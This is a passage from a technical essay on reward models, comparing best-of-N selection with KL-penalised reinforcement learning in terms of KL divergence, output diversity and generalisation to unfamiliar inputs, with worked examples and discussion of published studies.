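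An experiment can settle the matter for a given task by varying the training data of each network separately. The experimenter trains one generator on narrow data, such as posts from a single forum, and another on wide data from many forums. They do the same for two reward models, then run best-of-N with all four pairings on posts from outside the narrow forum. Invented win rates might look like this:

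| Generator | One output, no selection | Best-of-N, narrow reward model | Best-of-N, wide reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30 | 38 | 42 |
| Wide | 40 | 50 | 54 |

Narrowing both networks lowers the score by 16 points, from 54 to 38. The generator accounts for 12 points and the reward model for 4, whichever the experimenter narrows first. In real results, the split may depend on the order. A narrow reward model might rank the narrow generator's candidates well but fail on the more varied ones from the wide generator, and the experimenter would then have to report the reward model's effect separately for each generator.

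The narrow and wide datasets should contain the same number of examples, so that the effect of breadth isn't mixed with the effect of quantity. The two reward models should also be about equally accurate on pairs similar to their training data, so that they differ mainly in how accurate they are on other pairs. Their training pairs should include outputs from both generators in equal shares. Otherwise one generator's outputs would be overrepresented in training, which adds a second kind of distribution shift.

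Wang and colleagues took similar precautions when they crossed model families instead of datasets. They trained all their reward models on one pool of comparisons, to which SFT models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families contributed equally. With 20,000 pairs, the Qwen reward model was 86.6% accurate and the Llama one 79.7%, so they retrained the Qwen model on only 3,000 pairs, which lowered its accuracy to 79.5%.

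They then ran RL with every pairing of a Qwen or Llama generator and a Qwen or Llama reward model. With the Qwen generator, 41% and 43% of the reward gain did not appear under their independent reward models, compared with 61% and 66% with the Llama generator. Changing the reward model's family therefore changed this share by 2 or 5 points, while changing the generator's family changed it by 20 or 23. The Qwen generator was also larger (1.7 billion parameters to Llama's 1 billion), so size may explain part of the difference between generators. The reward model did determine which errors appeared. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, generators trained against the Qwen reward model invented details at least 97% of the time. Those trained against the Llama reward model did so at most 30% of the time, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

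### The set-up of Kirk and colleagues

Kirk and colleagues included three of the five systems: an SFT model, best-of-16 from that model, and an RL-trained model. They added best-of-16 to find out whether differences between SFT and RLHF came from the reward model or from the type of optimisation.

For summarisation, they built every network from LLaMA 7B. They trained the SFT model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. The main text gives about 64,000 comparisons for the reward model, but an appendix lists 92,858 in the training set alone. To save compute, they froze the first 80% of the layers, along with the embedding and unembedding layers, at all three training stages. They chose learning rates using only Reddit data, so the news articles did not affect model selection. They ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and stopped it early because the reward had levelled off after about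 250 steps. For best-of-16, they sampled candidates at temperature 0.7. GPT-4 then compared each system's summaries with reference summaries.

For instruction-following, they used the SFT model, reward model and RL-trained model released with AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for research on learning from feedback, rather than training their own. These models also started from LLaMA 7B. AlpacaFarm's demonstrations came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and its human annotators compared outputs of its own SFT model.

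The two tasks therefore differ in much more than the type of request. Best-of-16 beat RL on summaries but lost to it on instructions, and the cause could have been the task, the demonstrations, the reward model or the PPO settings. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't attribute the result to any one of them.

Temperature complicates comparisons of quality and diversity. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. In the cat-naming example, lowering it from 1 to 0.7 changes the probabilities of Shadow, Midnight and Soot from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 69%, 26% and 5%. The chance that two answers differ falls from 54% to 46% before any selection, and best-of-4 with the reward model that favours Soot returns Soot 20% of the time instead of 34%. Kirk and colleagues reported the quality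 of best-of-16 at temperature 0.7, having found that it did worse at 1, but they report a temperature of 1 for their diversity measurements. The good win rates for best-of-16 therefore come from a slightly different system than the diversity measurements.

Best-of-16 also generates 16 outputs per answer, and the reward model must score each one, while SFT and RL-trained models generate only one. The extra compute matters less for the causal question than for practical use, because keeping one of 16 outputs at random takes as much compute to generate and improves nothing. But a developer who reads that best-of-16 performs best should also know how much more compute it uses. In Bhatnagar's image experiment, the compute saved by using the RL-trained model would offset 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training after about 134,000 prompts. Training a copy of the model on best-of-16 outputs would have removed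 the difference in compute per answer.

Freezing layers may have weakened the reward model. In a side experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, freezing 80% of the layers lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 55.9% to 53.8%. We can't tell from this result how much accuracy LLaMA 7B lost, but a weaker reward model would make selection look less useful than it is.

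The results on news articles are also uncertain because GPT-4 and human labellers gave different results. Kirk and colleagues had people check 25 inputs from each test set, with two labellers per item. GPT-4 preferred the RL-trained model's news summaries to the references 24% of the time and the SFT model's only 8% of the time, while the labellers preferred each model's summaries to the references 30% of the time. With so few inputs, the difference could be due to chance, and GPT-4 agreed with the labellers on more than 70% of individual items. Still, the human check doesn't confirm that RL improved the news summaries.

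None of their experiments varies the generator's training data separately from the reward model's. They attributed the drop on news to the SFT model because the reward model was almost as accurate on news pairs as on Reddit pairs, but this evidence is indirect. A set of runs with OPT came closer. In these, they restricted training to posts of fewer than 245 words, to the more negative half of the data, or to one forum about relationships, and tested on the rest. They applied each restriction to both the demonstrations and the comparisons, so every generator was paired with a reward model that lacked the same data. They did train one reward model on the full data, but they used it as the judge. If they had also used it to choose outputs, it would have been judging its own choices.

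### Starting from the pretrained model

In all of these comparisons, the reward model selects among outputs from the SFT model, so the results show what it adds to a network that has already learned from demonstrations. It might add more, or something different, to one that hasn't. Comparing four systems, single outputs and best-of-N outputs from both the base model and the SFT model, would show whether a reward model can replace demonstrations or only refine what the model learned from them.

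A base model may respond to a request by continuing it or changing the subject, so the prompt has to make the task clear. Reddit posts are convenient because writers often end them with "TL;DR" and a summary, a pattern that probably appears in the pretraining data. Some candidates will still ignore the task, and a reward model could improve the results a great deal just by rejecting them. Selecting at random among the candidates that attempt the task would show how much of the improvement comes from rejecting the others. The candidates will also differ from the outputs in most preference datasets, so the reward model may be less accurate on them.

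Clear published cases of best-of-N from a purely pretrained language model, with a reward model learned from human preferences, are hard to find. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used such a reward model and started from the original language model instead of one trained on demonstrations of the task, but it used RL, which is the other side of the comparison. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (2025) compares best-of-N from a base model with supervised fine-tuning, but it is a formal study of a model that writes strings of bits, and its scorer learns from outputs marked right or wrong. Bhatnagar's study included PickScore, a picker that other researchers had trained on people's choices between images. When PickScore chose among up to 32 images from the generator without the RL step, its picks were less accurate than a single image from the RL version. However, the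 test measured whether an image matched the prompt, while PickScore had been trained on which image people liked.

Results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the starting point could matter for diversity. Besides the two versions of Olmo 3 that went through SFT, they examined six that went straight from the base model to RL. These six kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity on average, compared with 38% and 34% for the finished versions that had gone through SFT and DPO. In creative writing, which the RL did not reward, the versions without SFT kept nearly all of the diversity but beat the base model's stories only about half the time. They didn't use a reward model to select among outputs, so the study can't show how selection would have affected the base model's diversity.

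## Giving selection and reinforcement learning the same strength

N in best-of-N and β in KL-penalised RL each control how strongly high-scoring outputs gain probability, but no simple rule converts one into the other. Kirk and colleagues compared best-of-16 with PPO at β = 0.05, two settings that need not be equally strong. β alone doesn't fix the strength of an RL run, because the result also depends on how long training lasts, and Kirk and colleagues stopped PPO early.

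Suppose an RL-trained model has lost a third of the generator's variety, and that with the same reward model, best-of-2 might lose a tenth and best-of-64 two thirds (all invented figures). The choice of N would then determine whether RL appears to cause most of the loss (N = 2) or to protect variety (N = 64). The usual remedy is to compare the two methods at the same KL divergence from the generator, which requires knowing how KL depends on N for best-of-N and on β for RL.

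### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Suppose a generator writes one of four slogans, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores rarer slogans higher, from A as the worst to D as the best. Best-of-4 returns C when at least one of the four draws is C and none is D. The chance that none of the draws is D is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and the chance that none is C or D is 0.7⁴ = 0.240. The difference, 0.416, is the chance that best-of-4 returns C.

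The same reasoning works for any number of outputs. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the generator scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-N returns y with probability

π_N(y|x) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

The formula implies that best-of-N multiplies any output's probability by at most N, because an output can't be selected unless it appears among the N draws.

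To get the KL divergence, suppose that every single output is very improbable, as most long texts are. The rank F of a random draw is then almost a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. The largest of N such numbers has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for one draw. KL is the average of the log of that ratio, log N + (N−1)·log u, over the selected outputs. The average of log u among them is −1/N, which gives

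KL = log N − (N−1)/N

with natural logarithms. Many papers have used this expression as the exact value for best-of-N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. They also bounded how often a best-of-N output can beat a fresh draw according to the reward model that selected it. That win rate is at most N/(N+1), because the best of N+1 equivalent draws is among the first N with exactly that probability.

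| N | KL from the generator, at most | Win rate over one draw, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98.5% |
| 405 | 5.0 nats | 99.8% |
| about 60,000 | 10 nats | 99.998% |

Once N is large, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. The 405 candidates per prompt in the GRM experiments correspond to about 5 nats. If an RL-trained model is 10 nats from its generator, matching that distance with best-of-N would take too many samples to be practical.

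The KL formula is exact only in the limit where no output has appreciable probability. Beirami and colleagues show that it overestimates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely output. For N = 16, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Long summaries sampled at temperature 1 may well meet that condition, but short factual answers don't. When they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula's value was already far too high at N = 20.

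The error can grow without limit. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, selection can move it at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. With the four slogans and the reward reversed so that the common slogan A is best, best-of-16 is 0.91 nats from the generator, half of what the formula gives.

Beirami and colleagues therefore propose an estimator that uses the generator's probability ε for each selected output. Let q = 1 − (1−ε)ᴺ be the chance that this output appears among N draws. The estimate is

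(1−q)·[log N + (N−1)·log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + q·log(q/ε)

averaged over the selected outputs. When ε is tiny it reduces to the usual formula, and when the output is almost sure to appear it is close to log(1/ε). For the reversed slogans at N = 16 it gives 0.91, which is correct to two decimals. The authors conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL. Tens of thousands of random numerical cases agree, but they have no proof.

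### The tilted distribution

KL-penalised RL maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the generator π₀. The best possible solution is the tilted distribution

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this definition to r = β·log(π*/π₀) + β·log Z and put it into the objective. For any distribution π, the terms collapse to

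β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Faria and Smith interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, where the generator is the prior over answers and exp(r/β) is proportional to the likelihood that people would approve of an answer.

Best-of-N also tilts the generator, but by rank. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that outputs have the same order under the original reward as under the log of the ratio between best-of-N's probabilities and the generator's. For improbable outputs, this log ratio is log N + (N−1)·log F(y). Best-of-N and π* therefore coincide if the reward is a straight-line function of log F. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that this is the only case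 in which they coincide exactly, for a model with continuous outputs and no ties.

There is no reason to expect real reward models to meet that condition. Suppose the scores for one input follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.77, whereas a tilted distribution with the same KL divergence (1.84 nats) raises it by 1.92. This difference is small, but the two methods can assign very different probabilities to individual outputs.

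The tilt and best-of-N treat near-ties differently. If two outputs have exactly the same reward, the tilt keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the generator, and so does best-of-N with random tie-breaking. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses the tilt's preservation of this ratio as its benchmark for a training method that preserves diversity. But learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, and best-of-N treats a difference of 0.01 like a difference of 10. For two equally probable outputs with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, best-of-16 returns the better one more than 99.99% of the time, while the tilted distribution returns it 55% of the time at β = 0.05.

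Very large differences in score, by contrast, affect the tilt more than best-of-16. If the reward model mistakenly gives one strange output an enormous score, best-of-16 can make that output at most 16 times as likely, while the tilt has no such limit and could make it thousands of times as likely.

The two methods also distribute KL differently across inputs. Best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats on every input. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the tilted distribution has a KL of s²/(2β²) nats, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the KL. At β = 0.52, inputs with s = 0.5, 1 and 2 have KLs of 0.46, 1.8 and 7.4 nats. A model could therefore match best-of-16's average KL while hardly changing on some inputs and changing a lot on others.

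Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a method's KL is no higher than the tilted distribution's and its average reward is at most ε lower, its output distribution is within ε/β nats of the tilted one. At β = 0.05, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a distance of up to 0.2 nats. So an RL-trained model and best-of-N must behave alike if both reach nearly the highest reward available at their shared KL. If their diversity differs greatly at equal KL, at least one of them is getting less reward than it could at that KL.

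Yang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as outputs get longer, if the model draws every token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Both results assume that N grows exponentially with length. At a KL of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need e¹⁰, or about 22,000, draws. The theorems help explain why best-of-N does so well for its KL in practice, but they don't justify treating best-of-16 as the RL optimum.

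### Drawing from the tilted distribution without training

Nobody can compute Z for real text, since it sums over every possible output, but three kinds of sampler avoid the need for it.

In rejection sampling, the experimenter draws an output from the generator and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is at least as high as any reward the model can give. Accepted outputs follow π* exactly, but obtaining one can take a great many draws. With β = 0.05, an output that scores one point below r_max has an acceptance probability of about two in a billion. A lower r_max speeds up sampling, but every output that scores above it then has the same acceptance probability, so sampling no longer favours the higher-reward outputs among them.

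A simpler rule, which Beirami and colleagues analysed under the name "rewind-and-repeat", accepts the first output above a fixed reward threshold. If a fraction w of draws pass, its KL is log(1/w) and it needs 1/w draws on average. Outputs above the threshold keep their relative probabilities under the generator, so the rule samples from a truncated generator, not from π*. At a KL of 1.84 nats, it needs about 6 draws on average and has a 92% win rate over a single draw, while best-of-N needs 16 draws and has a 94% win rate.

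Reweighting a pool takes a fixed amount of compute. The experimenter draws T outputs, weights each in proportion to exp(r/β), and picks one at random according to the weights. This approaches π* as T grows. If good outputs are rare, the pool may contain none, or one candidate may take nearly all the weight. At β = 0.05, a candidate whose reward is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's gets 55 times its weight, and the method is in effect best-of-T. Like best-of-T, it can't make any output more than T times as likely, so its KL can't exceed log T.

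Faria and Smith used such weights to combine 1,024 samples from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. On a test of following explicit instructions, choosing the answer that most resembled the others gave 72.6% accuracy, and weighting the comparison by reward lowered this to 49.5%. Accuracy would fall like this if a few samples took most of the weight, but errors in the reward model could also explain the drop.

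Their own sampler is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output is a modified version of the one before. Each step picks a random position in the current answer, lets the generator rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β)·L_old/L_new)

where L is length in tokens. The length ratio corrects for the fact that a longer text has more positions to choose from. The generator's own probabilities cancel out of the rule, so the method works even with a model that reveals only its text.

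The chain reaches π* only in the long run, and may do so slowly. Successive answers share everything before the chosen position. In a 100-token answer, only one proposal in ten starts within the first ten tokens, so if half of those are accepted, the opening changes about once in 20 steps. Successive answers will therefore look alike even if π* is diverse. To measure per-input diversity, an experimenter should start many separate chains and take one late sample from each.

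Faria and Smith's sampler averaged 67.1% over five tests after combining 1,024 samples into one answer, compared with 53.5% for best-of-1,024. The two methods were not compared at equal strength, because Faria and Smith set β so that the chain accepted about half its proposals. This helps the chain move but has no connection to the KL of best-of-N or of a trained model.

### Four outputs, and no fixed effect on diversity

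In the cat example, whether best-of-4 raised or lowered variety depended on the reward model's ranking. In the four-slogan example, it also depends on N. Entropy, the average of −log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is. For four outputs, it ranges from zero, when one output is certain, to log 4 = 1.386 nats. The generator's entropy is 1.280 nats.

| Reward model favours | Method | A | B | C | D | Entropy | KL |
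|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Generator | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.280 | 0 |
| Rarer slogans | Best-of-2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.339 | 0.157 |
| Rarer slogans | Best-of-4 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 1.156 | 0.587 |
| Commoner slogans | Best-of-2 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.176 |
| Commoner slogans | Best-of-4 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.416 | 0.540 |

If the reward model favours the rarer slogans, best-of-2 moves probability from A to C and D, which evens out the distribution. Best-of-4 moves so much that A almost disappears, which makes the distribution uneven again. So the same generator and reward model can increase diversity at one N and reduce it at another. If the reward model favours the more common slogans, entropy already falls at best-of-2, and best-of-4 removes two thirds of it.

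Selection therefore has no fixed effect on diversity. As β comes down from a very high value, the entropy of the tilted distribution initially changes at a rate of −Cov(r, log π₀) per unit of 1/β, where Cov is the covariance across the generator's outputs. Diversity therefore starts to rise if reward and log-probability are negatively correlated, and to fall if they are positively correlated. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in human ratings would make the correlation positive. An experimenter can check the correlation before any selection or RL by plotting reward against log-probability for a few hundred samples.

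The example also shows why a given N doesn't correspond to a single β. If the slogans' scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a tilted distribution matches the KL of best-of-4 at β ≈ 0.95 when rarer slogans score higher, but at β ≈ 0.56 when more common ones do.

Even at equal KL, best-of-N and the tilted distribution don't have exactly the same diversity. With the rarer slogans favoured and both methods at 0.587 nats, the tilted distribution has an entropy of about 1.21 and an average score of 2.13, compared with 1.156 and 2.08 for best-of-4. This gap arises without any RL algorithm, so a similar gap between best-of-N and a trained model is not by itself evidence that PPO did something wrong. In an example with three outputs, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N and the tilt gave visibly different probabilities, although their curves of win rate against KL almost coincided.

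### Matching the two methods

It makes sense to start with the RL-trained model's KL and choose N to match it, because N can be changed without more training. The KL has to be measured, not calculated from the penalty coefficient β in the training settings. Some RL runs have no KL penalty, and so no β. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that, for a simplified problem with several equally good answers, RL without the penalty ends up giving only one of them, while RL with the penalty can keep them in their original proportions.

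To estimate the KL, the experimenter samples outputs from the RL-trained model on the test inputs and averages log π_RL(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). This estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose an RL-trained model names the black cat from the introduction with exactly the probabilities of best-of-4. A sample of Midnight contributes 0.56 nats, Soot 1.24 and Shadow −1.53. The true KL is 0.52 nats, but a small batch could easily give a negative estimate, even though a KL divergence can't be negative.

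A common correction adds π₀(y|x)/π_RL(y|x) − 1 to each term, which makes every term non-negative without changing the average. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the variance of the corrected estimate can be unbounded, because the ratio becomes very large when the trained model writes something to which the generator assigns a far higher probability. The paper's alternative computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled text, then adds up the results. If the cat's name were a single token, this method would give 0.52 whichever name was sampled. The estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple method.

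The KL total has to cover the whole output, because the best-of-N formula gives the KL for a whole output. Even 0.04 nats per token adds up to 1.84 nats over a 46-token summary, which is about the KL of best-of-16.

Both methods also need the same starting distribution. If best-of-16 draws its candidates at temperature 0.7, as Kirk and colleagues did for their quality results, its KL divergence of 1.84 nats is measured from the generator at temperature 0.7. The KL penalty in PPO is usually measured from the generator at temperature 1. The best-of-16 formula therefore leaves out the shift caused by lowering the temperature. The simplest solution is to sample every system at temperature 1 in the main comparison and report other temperatures separately.

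The next step is to choose the N for which log N − (N−1)/N is closest to the measured KL. For a model at 3 nats, N is about 54. If the outputs are short or predictable, the experimenter should use the estimator of Beirami and colleagues instead of the formula. Otherwise selection will be weaker than the experimenter thinks, and some of the difference in strength will look like an effect of RL. The win rates in the first table help catch mistakes in the code. Under the reward model used for selection, best-of-16 should beat a fresh draw about 94% of the time, and a much lower rate suggests many duplicate outputs, tied scores or a bug.

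For the tilted distribution, the experimenter can estimate the KL from a pool of T generator samples and lower β until the estimate reaches the target. With weights wᵢ proportional to exp(rᵢ/β) and summing to 1, the KL is approximately Σ wᵢ·log(T·wᵢ). If the estimate is close to its maximum of log T, the pool is too small. Faria and Smith derive a shortcut, which they call a rough equivalence, that gives β from N and the spread of the scores. For bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1, it gives β ≈ 0.62 at N = 16. The tilted distribution then has a KL of about 1.3 nats, well short of 1.84, so the shortcut gives only a starting point for finding β.

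Even when selection and reinforcement learning have the same average KL, their KL can differ on individual inputs. The experimenter should therefore also compare KL on each input, or group the inputs by the RL-trained model's KL and choose a separate N for each group.

Sometimes matching the RL-trained model's KL would take an N too large to run. The experimenter can then lower that KL by training the model again with a stronger penalty or by using an earlier checkpoint. An early checkpoint may get less reward than a finished run at the same KL, so the choice can affect the comparison. Another option is to plot whole curves, with KL on the horizontal axis and judged quality, generalisation gap or diversity on the vertical one. The selection curve has points at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the RL curve has points from a series of checkpoints or several values of β. Yang and colleagues describe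 curves of reward against KL as the common practice for comparing methods, and the same plot works for the other measures. The curves allow a comparison only over the range of KL that both cover. Extending the selection curve to 10 nats by eye would be unsafe, because true quality can start to fall while the reward is still rising.

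## Measuring what the reward model adds on unfamiliar inputs

Matching KL gives selection and RL the same strength, but the reward model may still rank outputs poorly when the inputs change. If a reward model trained on Reddit summaries ranks news summaries badly, selection adds little and could even do harm. Testing for this requires suitable test sets, a check on the reward model's rankings and a measure of the final outputs' quality.

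### Building the test

A single unfamiliar test set can't show whether selection fails gradually or suddenly, so it is better to use several, each further from the training data than the last. For a model trained on Reddit posts, these might be posts from other forums, then news articles, then court judgments. Kirk and colleagues tested instruction following this way. Their familiar test set was a new batch of instructions that no model could have seen, generated by the same method as the training set. The milder shift was AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from several open datasets. The harder one was their own Sequential Instructions, whose requests contain several related steps. One request asks for five emotions to be sorted into two categories, with an explanation for each placement.

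Multi-step requests may be harder as well as less familiar. Training a second generator and reward model on them would help separate the two effects. Suppose the original system scores 55% on familiar requests and 30% on multi-step ones, and the second system scores 45% on the multi-step ones. Then about 10 points of the original system's 25-point drop come from difficulty and 15 from unfamiliarity.

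The experimenter should choose every setting, including the learning rate, checkpoint, N and temperature, using only familiar validation data. Picking the checkpoint that does best on news would make the news results too optimistic a guide to performance on untested types of text. It would also favour RL over best-of-N, because RL has more settings to tune.

The reward model needs its own test under each shift. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two ways in which a pair of outputs can be unfamiliar. In a prompt shift the inputs change, for example from Reddit posts to news. In a response shift the inputs stay the same but a different model writes the outputs. Best-of-N on news usually involves both, because the generator is often not the model that wrote the training pairs. For each test set, the experimenter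 should therefore measure:

1. The reward model's accuracy on existing labelled pairs, and how often annotators agree with one another on those pairs.
2. Its accuracy on pairs drawn from the generator's own outputs, with new labels from people or an independent judge.
3. The quality of the final outputs from the generator alone, from selection and from the RL-trained model.

### When the measures disagree

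An experimenter can report head-to-head change as well as absolute performance and the generalisation gap. Head-to-head change is how one system's win rate over another changes across test sets. In this invented example, the same reward model looks different on each of the three measures.

| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator against references | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
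| Best-of-16 against references | 50% | 25% | −25 points |
| Best-of-16 against generator | 70% | 75% | +5 points |

Best-of-16 does better than the generator on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Its gap between the two is 5 points larger than the generator's, which suggests that selection generalises worse. But in direct comparison, its lead over the generator is larger on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that selection generalises better.

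The figures are consistent under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one system beats another are the ratio of their odds against a common opponent. On familiar inputs, the odds against the references are 3 to 7 for the generator and 1 to 1 for best-of-16. The ratio is 2.33, which gives best-of-16 a 70% win rate against the generator. On unfamiliar inputs, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 3, a ratio of 3, which gives 75%. Selection improves the odds more on unfamiliar inputs but adds fewer percentage points, because the generator wins only 10% of the time to begin with.

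The gap also depends on the references. If the reference summaries for news articles are better than those for Reddit posts, every system's win rate falls on news, even if its summaries are just as good. Comparing the systems directly avoids this problem, but it can't show whether either one is any good. A developer deciding what to deploy needs the absolute figures on unfamiliar inputs, while testing whether the reward model's contribution survives the shift also requires the gap and the direct comparison.

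### The results from 2023

In summarisation, Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 beat the RL-trained model, which beat the SFT model, on both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. Selecting outputs with the reward model therefore improved performance on unfamiliar inputs but did not narrow the gap between Reddit and news.

The small human check didn't include best-of-16, so only GPT-4's judgements support its lead. For the other two systems, the check shows how much the gap between them can depend on the judge.

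| Judge | Model | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| GPT-4 | RL-trained | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| People | SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| People | RL-trained | 48% | 30% | 18 points |

RL halved the gap according to GPT-4's judgements but nearly doubled it according to the labellers'. With only 25 inputs from each test set, each gap has a standard error of roughly 10 to 14 points, so neither comparison is reliable.

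In instruction-following, the RL-trained model did best on all three test sets, best-of-16 came second and SFT last. On AlpacaEval, the milder shift, the three systems had similar generalisation gaps. But when compared directly with SFT, both best-of-16 and the RL-trained model did about 3.5 points better on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. On Sequential Instructions, the RL-trained model had a clearly smaller gap than the others. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage over SFT may grow with the size of the shift. One hard test set isn't enough to establish that trend, and its multi-step requests differ from the training instructions in structure as well as distance.

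The OPT experiments used the three splits of the Reddit data, by post length, sentiment and forum, with models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters and best-of-64 instead of best-of-16. At the largest size, best-of-64 scored highest and SFT lowest, including on the unfamiliar half of every split. At intermediate sizes, RL did better than best-of-64. Best-of-64 began to help only above 350 million parameters, which makes sense because the reward models at 125 million and 350 million ranked pairs no better than chance (48.2% and 49.8% in the test of frozen layers).

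These splits were fairly gentle tests. Restricting the SFT model's training data by sentiment or forum produced almost no generalisation gap, and only the split by length caused a noticeable one. The reward model used as judge may also have shared some errors with the reward models that picked the outputs. The OPT results support the summarisation ordering with a different base model, but they provide little evidence about large shifts.

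### Did the generator cause the drop on news?

Kirk and colleagues attribute the equal gaps of SFT and best-of-16 to the reward model's good generalisation. Its accuracy was 75.8% on pairs of Reddit summaries and 71.6% on pairs of news summaries. Annotators also agreed less often about news, so noisier labels could explain part of that difference. Kirk and colleagues argue that if both the generator and the reward model had got worse on news, the losses would have compounded and best-of-16 would have had a larger gap than SFT. They conclude that best-of-16's whole drop in performance came from the generator.

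A rough calculation supports the point about labels. Suppose each annotator picks the better summary with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1−q)². Agreement was about 70% for Reddit and 66% for news, so q ≈ 0.82 and q ≈ 0.78. A reward model that judged both kinds of summary equally well would then fall from 75.8% to about 73.1% because the news labels are noisier. Label noise therefore explains 2.7 of the 4.2 points and leaves 1.5 unexplained. This split is approximate because real pairs vary in difficulty.

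Accuracy on these pairs is a less certain guide to how well the reward model chose among the generator's samples. The labelled pairs were fixed in advance, while best-of-16 compares 16 summaries of one article by one model. Those summaries may be closer in quality and so harder to rank, and the result depends on the few that score highest. A reward model could be accurate on the fixed pairs because it rejects obviously bad summaries, yet choose almost at random among the good ones.

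A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Let quality and the reward model's errors both follow normal distributions, and let ρ be the correlation between score and quality. The reward model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and best-of-16 raises average quality by 1.77·ρ·s, where s is the standard deviation of quality among the candidates. If the labels were perfect, accuracies of 75.8% and 71.6% would correspond to ρ ≈ 0.72 and ρ ≈ 0.63, and selection would gain about 13% less on news. Now suppose the 16 candidates vary only half as much in quality as the labelled pairs, while the reward model's errors stay the same size. Its accuracy among candidates would be 65% on Reddit and 62% on news, and selection would gain about 20% less on news. A fall of 4.2 points on fixed pairs isn't necessarily small.

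The final outputs are more direct evidence than the pair accuracies. Since SFT and best-of-16 had the same gap, selection added about as many points to the win rate on news as on Reddit. But a worse reward model could still produce this result. In the formula, a 13% fall in ρ would be cancelled if the candidates' quality varied 15% more on news. Quality might well vary more on unfamiliar articles, because some summaries could go badly wrong while others don't.

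To check for this, an experimenter can compare the reward model with a perfect picker on the same candidates. The useful number is the share of the available gain that the reward model achieves:

(selected − random) / (best available − random)

If random choice gives a quality of 40, the reward model's choice 52 and the best available candidate 64, selection adds 12 of a possible 24 points, so the share is 50%. If the three figures on news were 25, 37 and 57, selection would still add 12 points, but out of a possible 32, so the share would fall to 37.5%. The reward model would be selecting less well on news, even though more improvement was available.

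The claim about the generator is therefore plausible for this shift, but the published measurements don't prove it. Training the two networks on all four combinations of narrow and wide data would test it directly.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

All of this concerns explicit reward models, which put a scoring layer on the hidden state. An implicit reward model, which DPO produces as a by-product, scores an answer without that layer, using β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. This measures how much more probable the answer is under the trained language model π than under the starting model π₀. Both types can select outputs and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, but they generalise differently.

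*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* traces the difference to what a training step changes. Suppose the hidden states are fixed, and let h⁺ and h⁻ be those of the preferred and rejected answers. A training step on this pair changes the explicit score of a new answer with hidden state h by an amount proportional to

h·(h⁺ − h⁻)

The score rises if the new answer's hidden state is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, even if the new and preferred answers share no words. The implicit score also depends on which tokens the answers contain, because training raises the probability of particular tokens.

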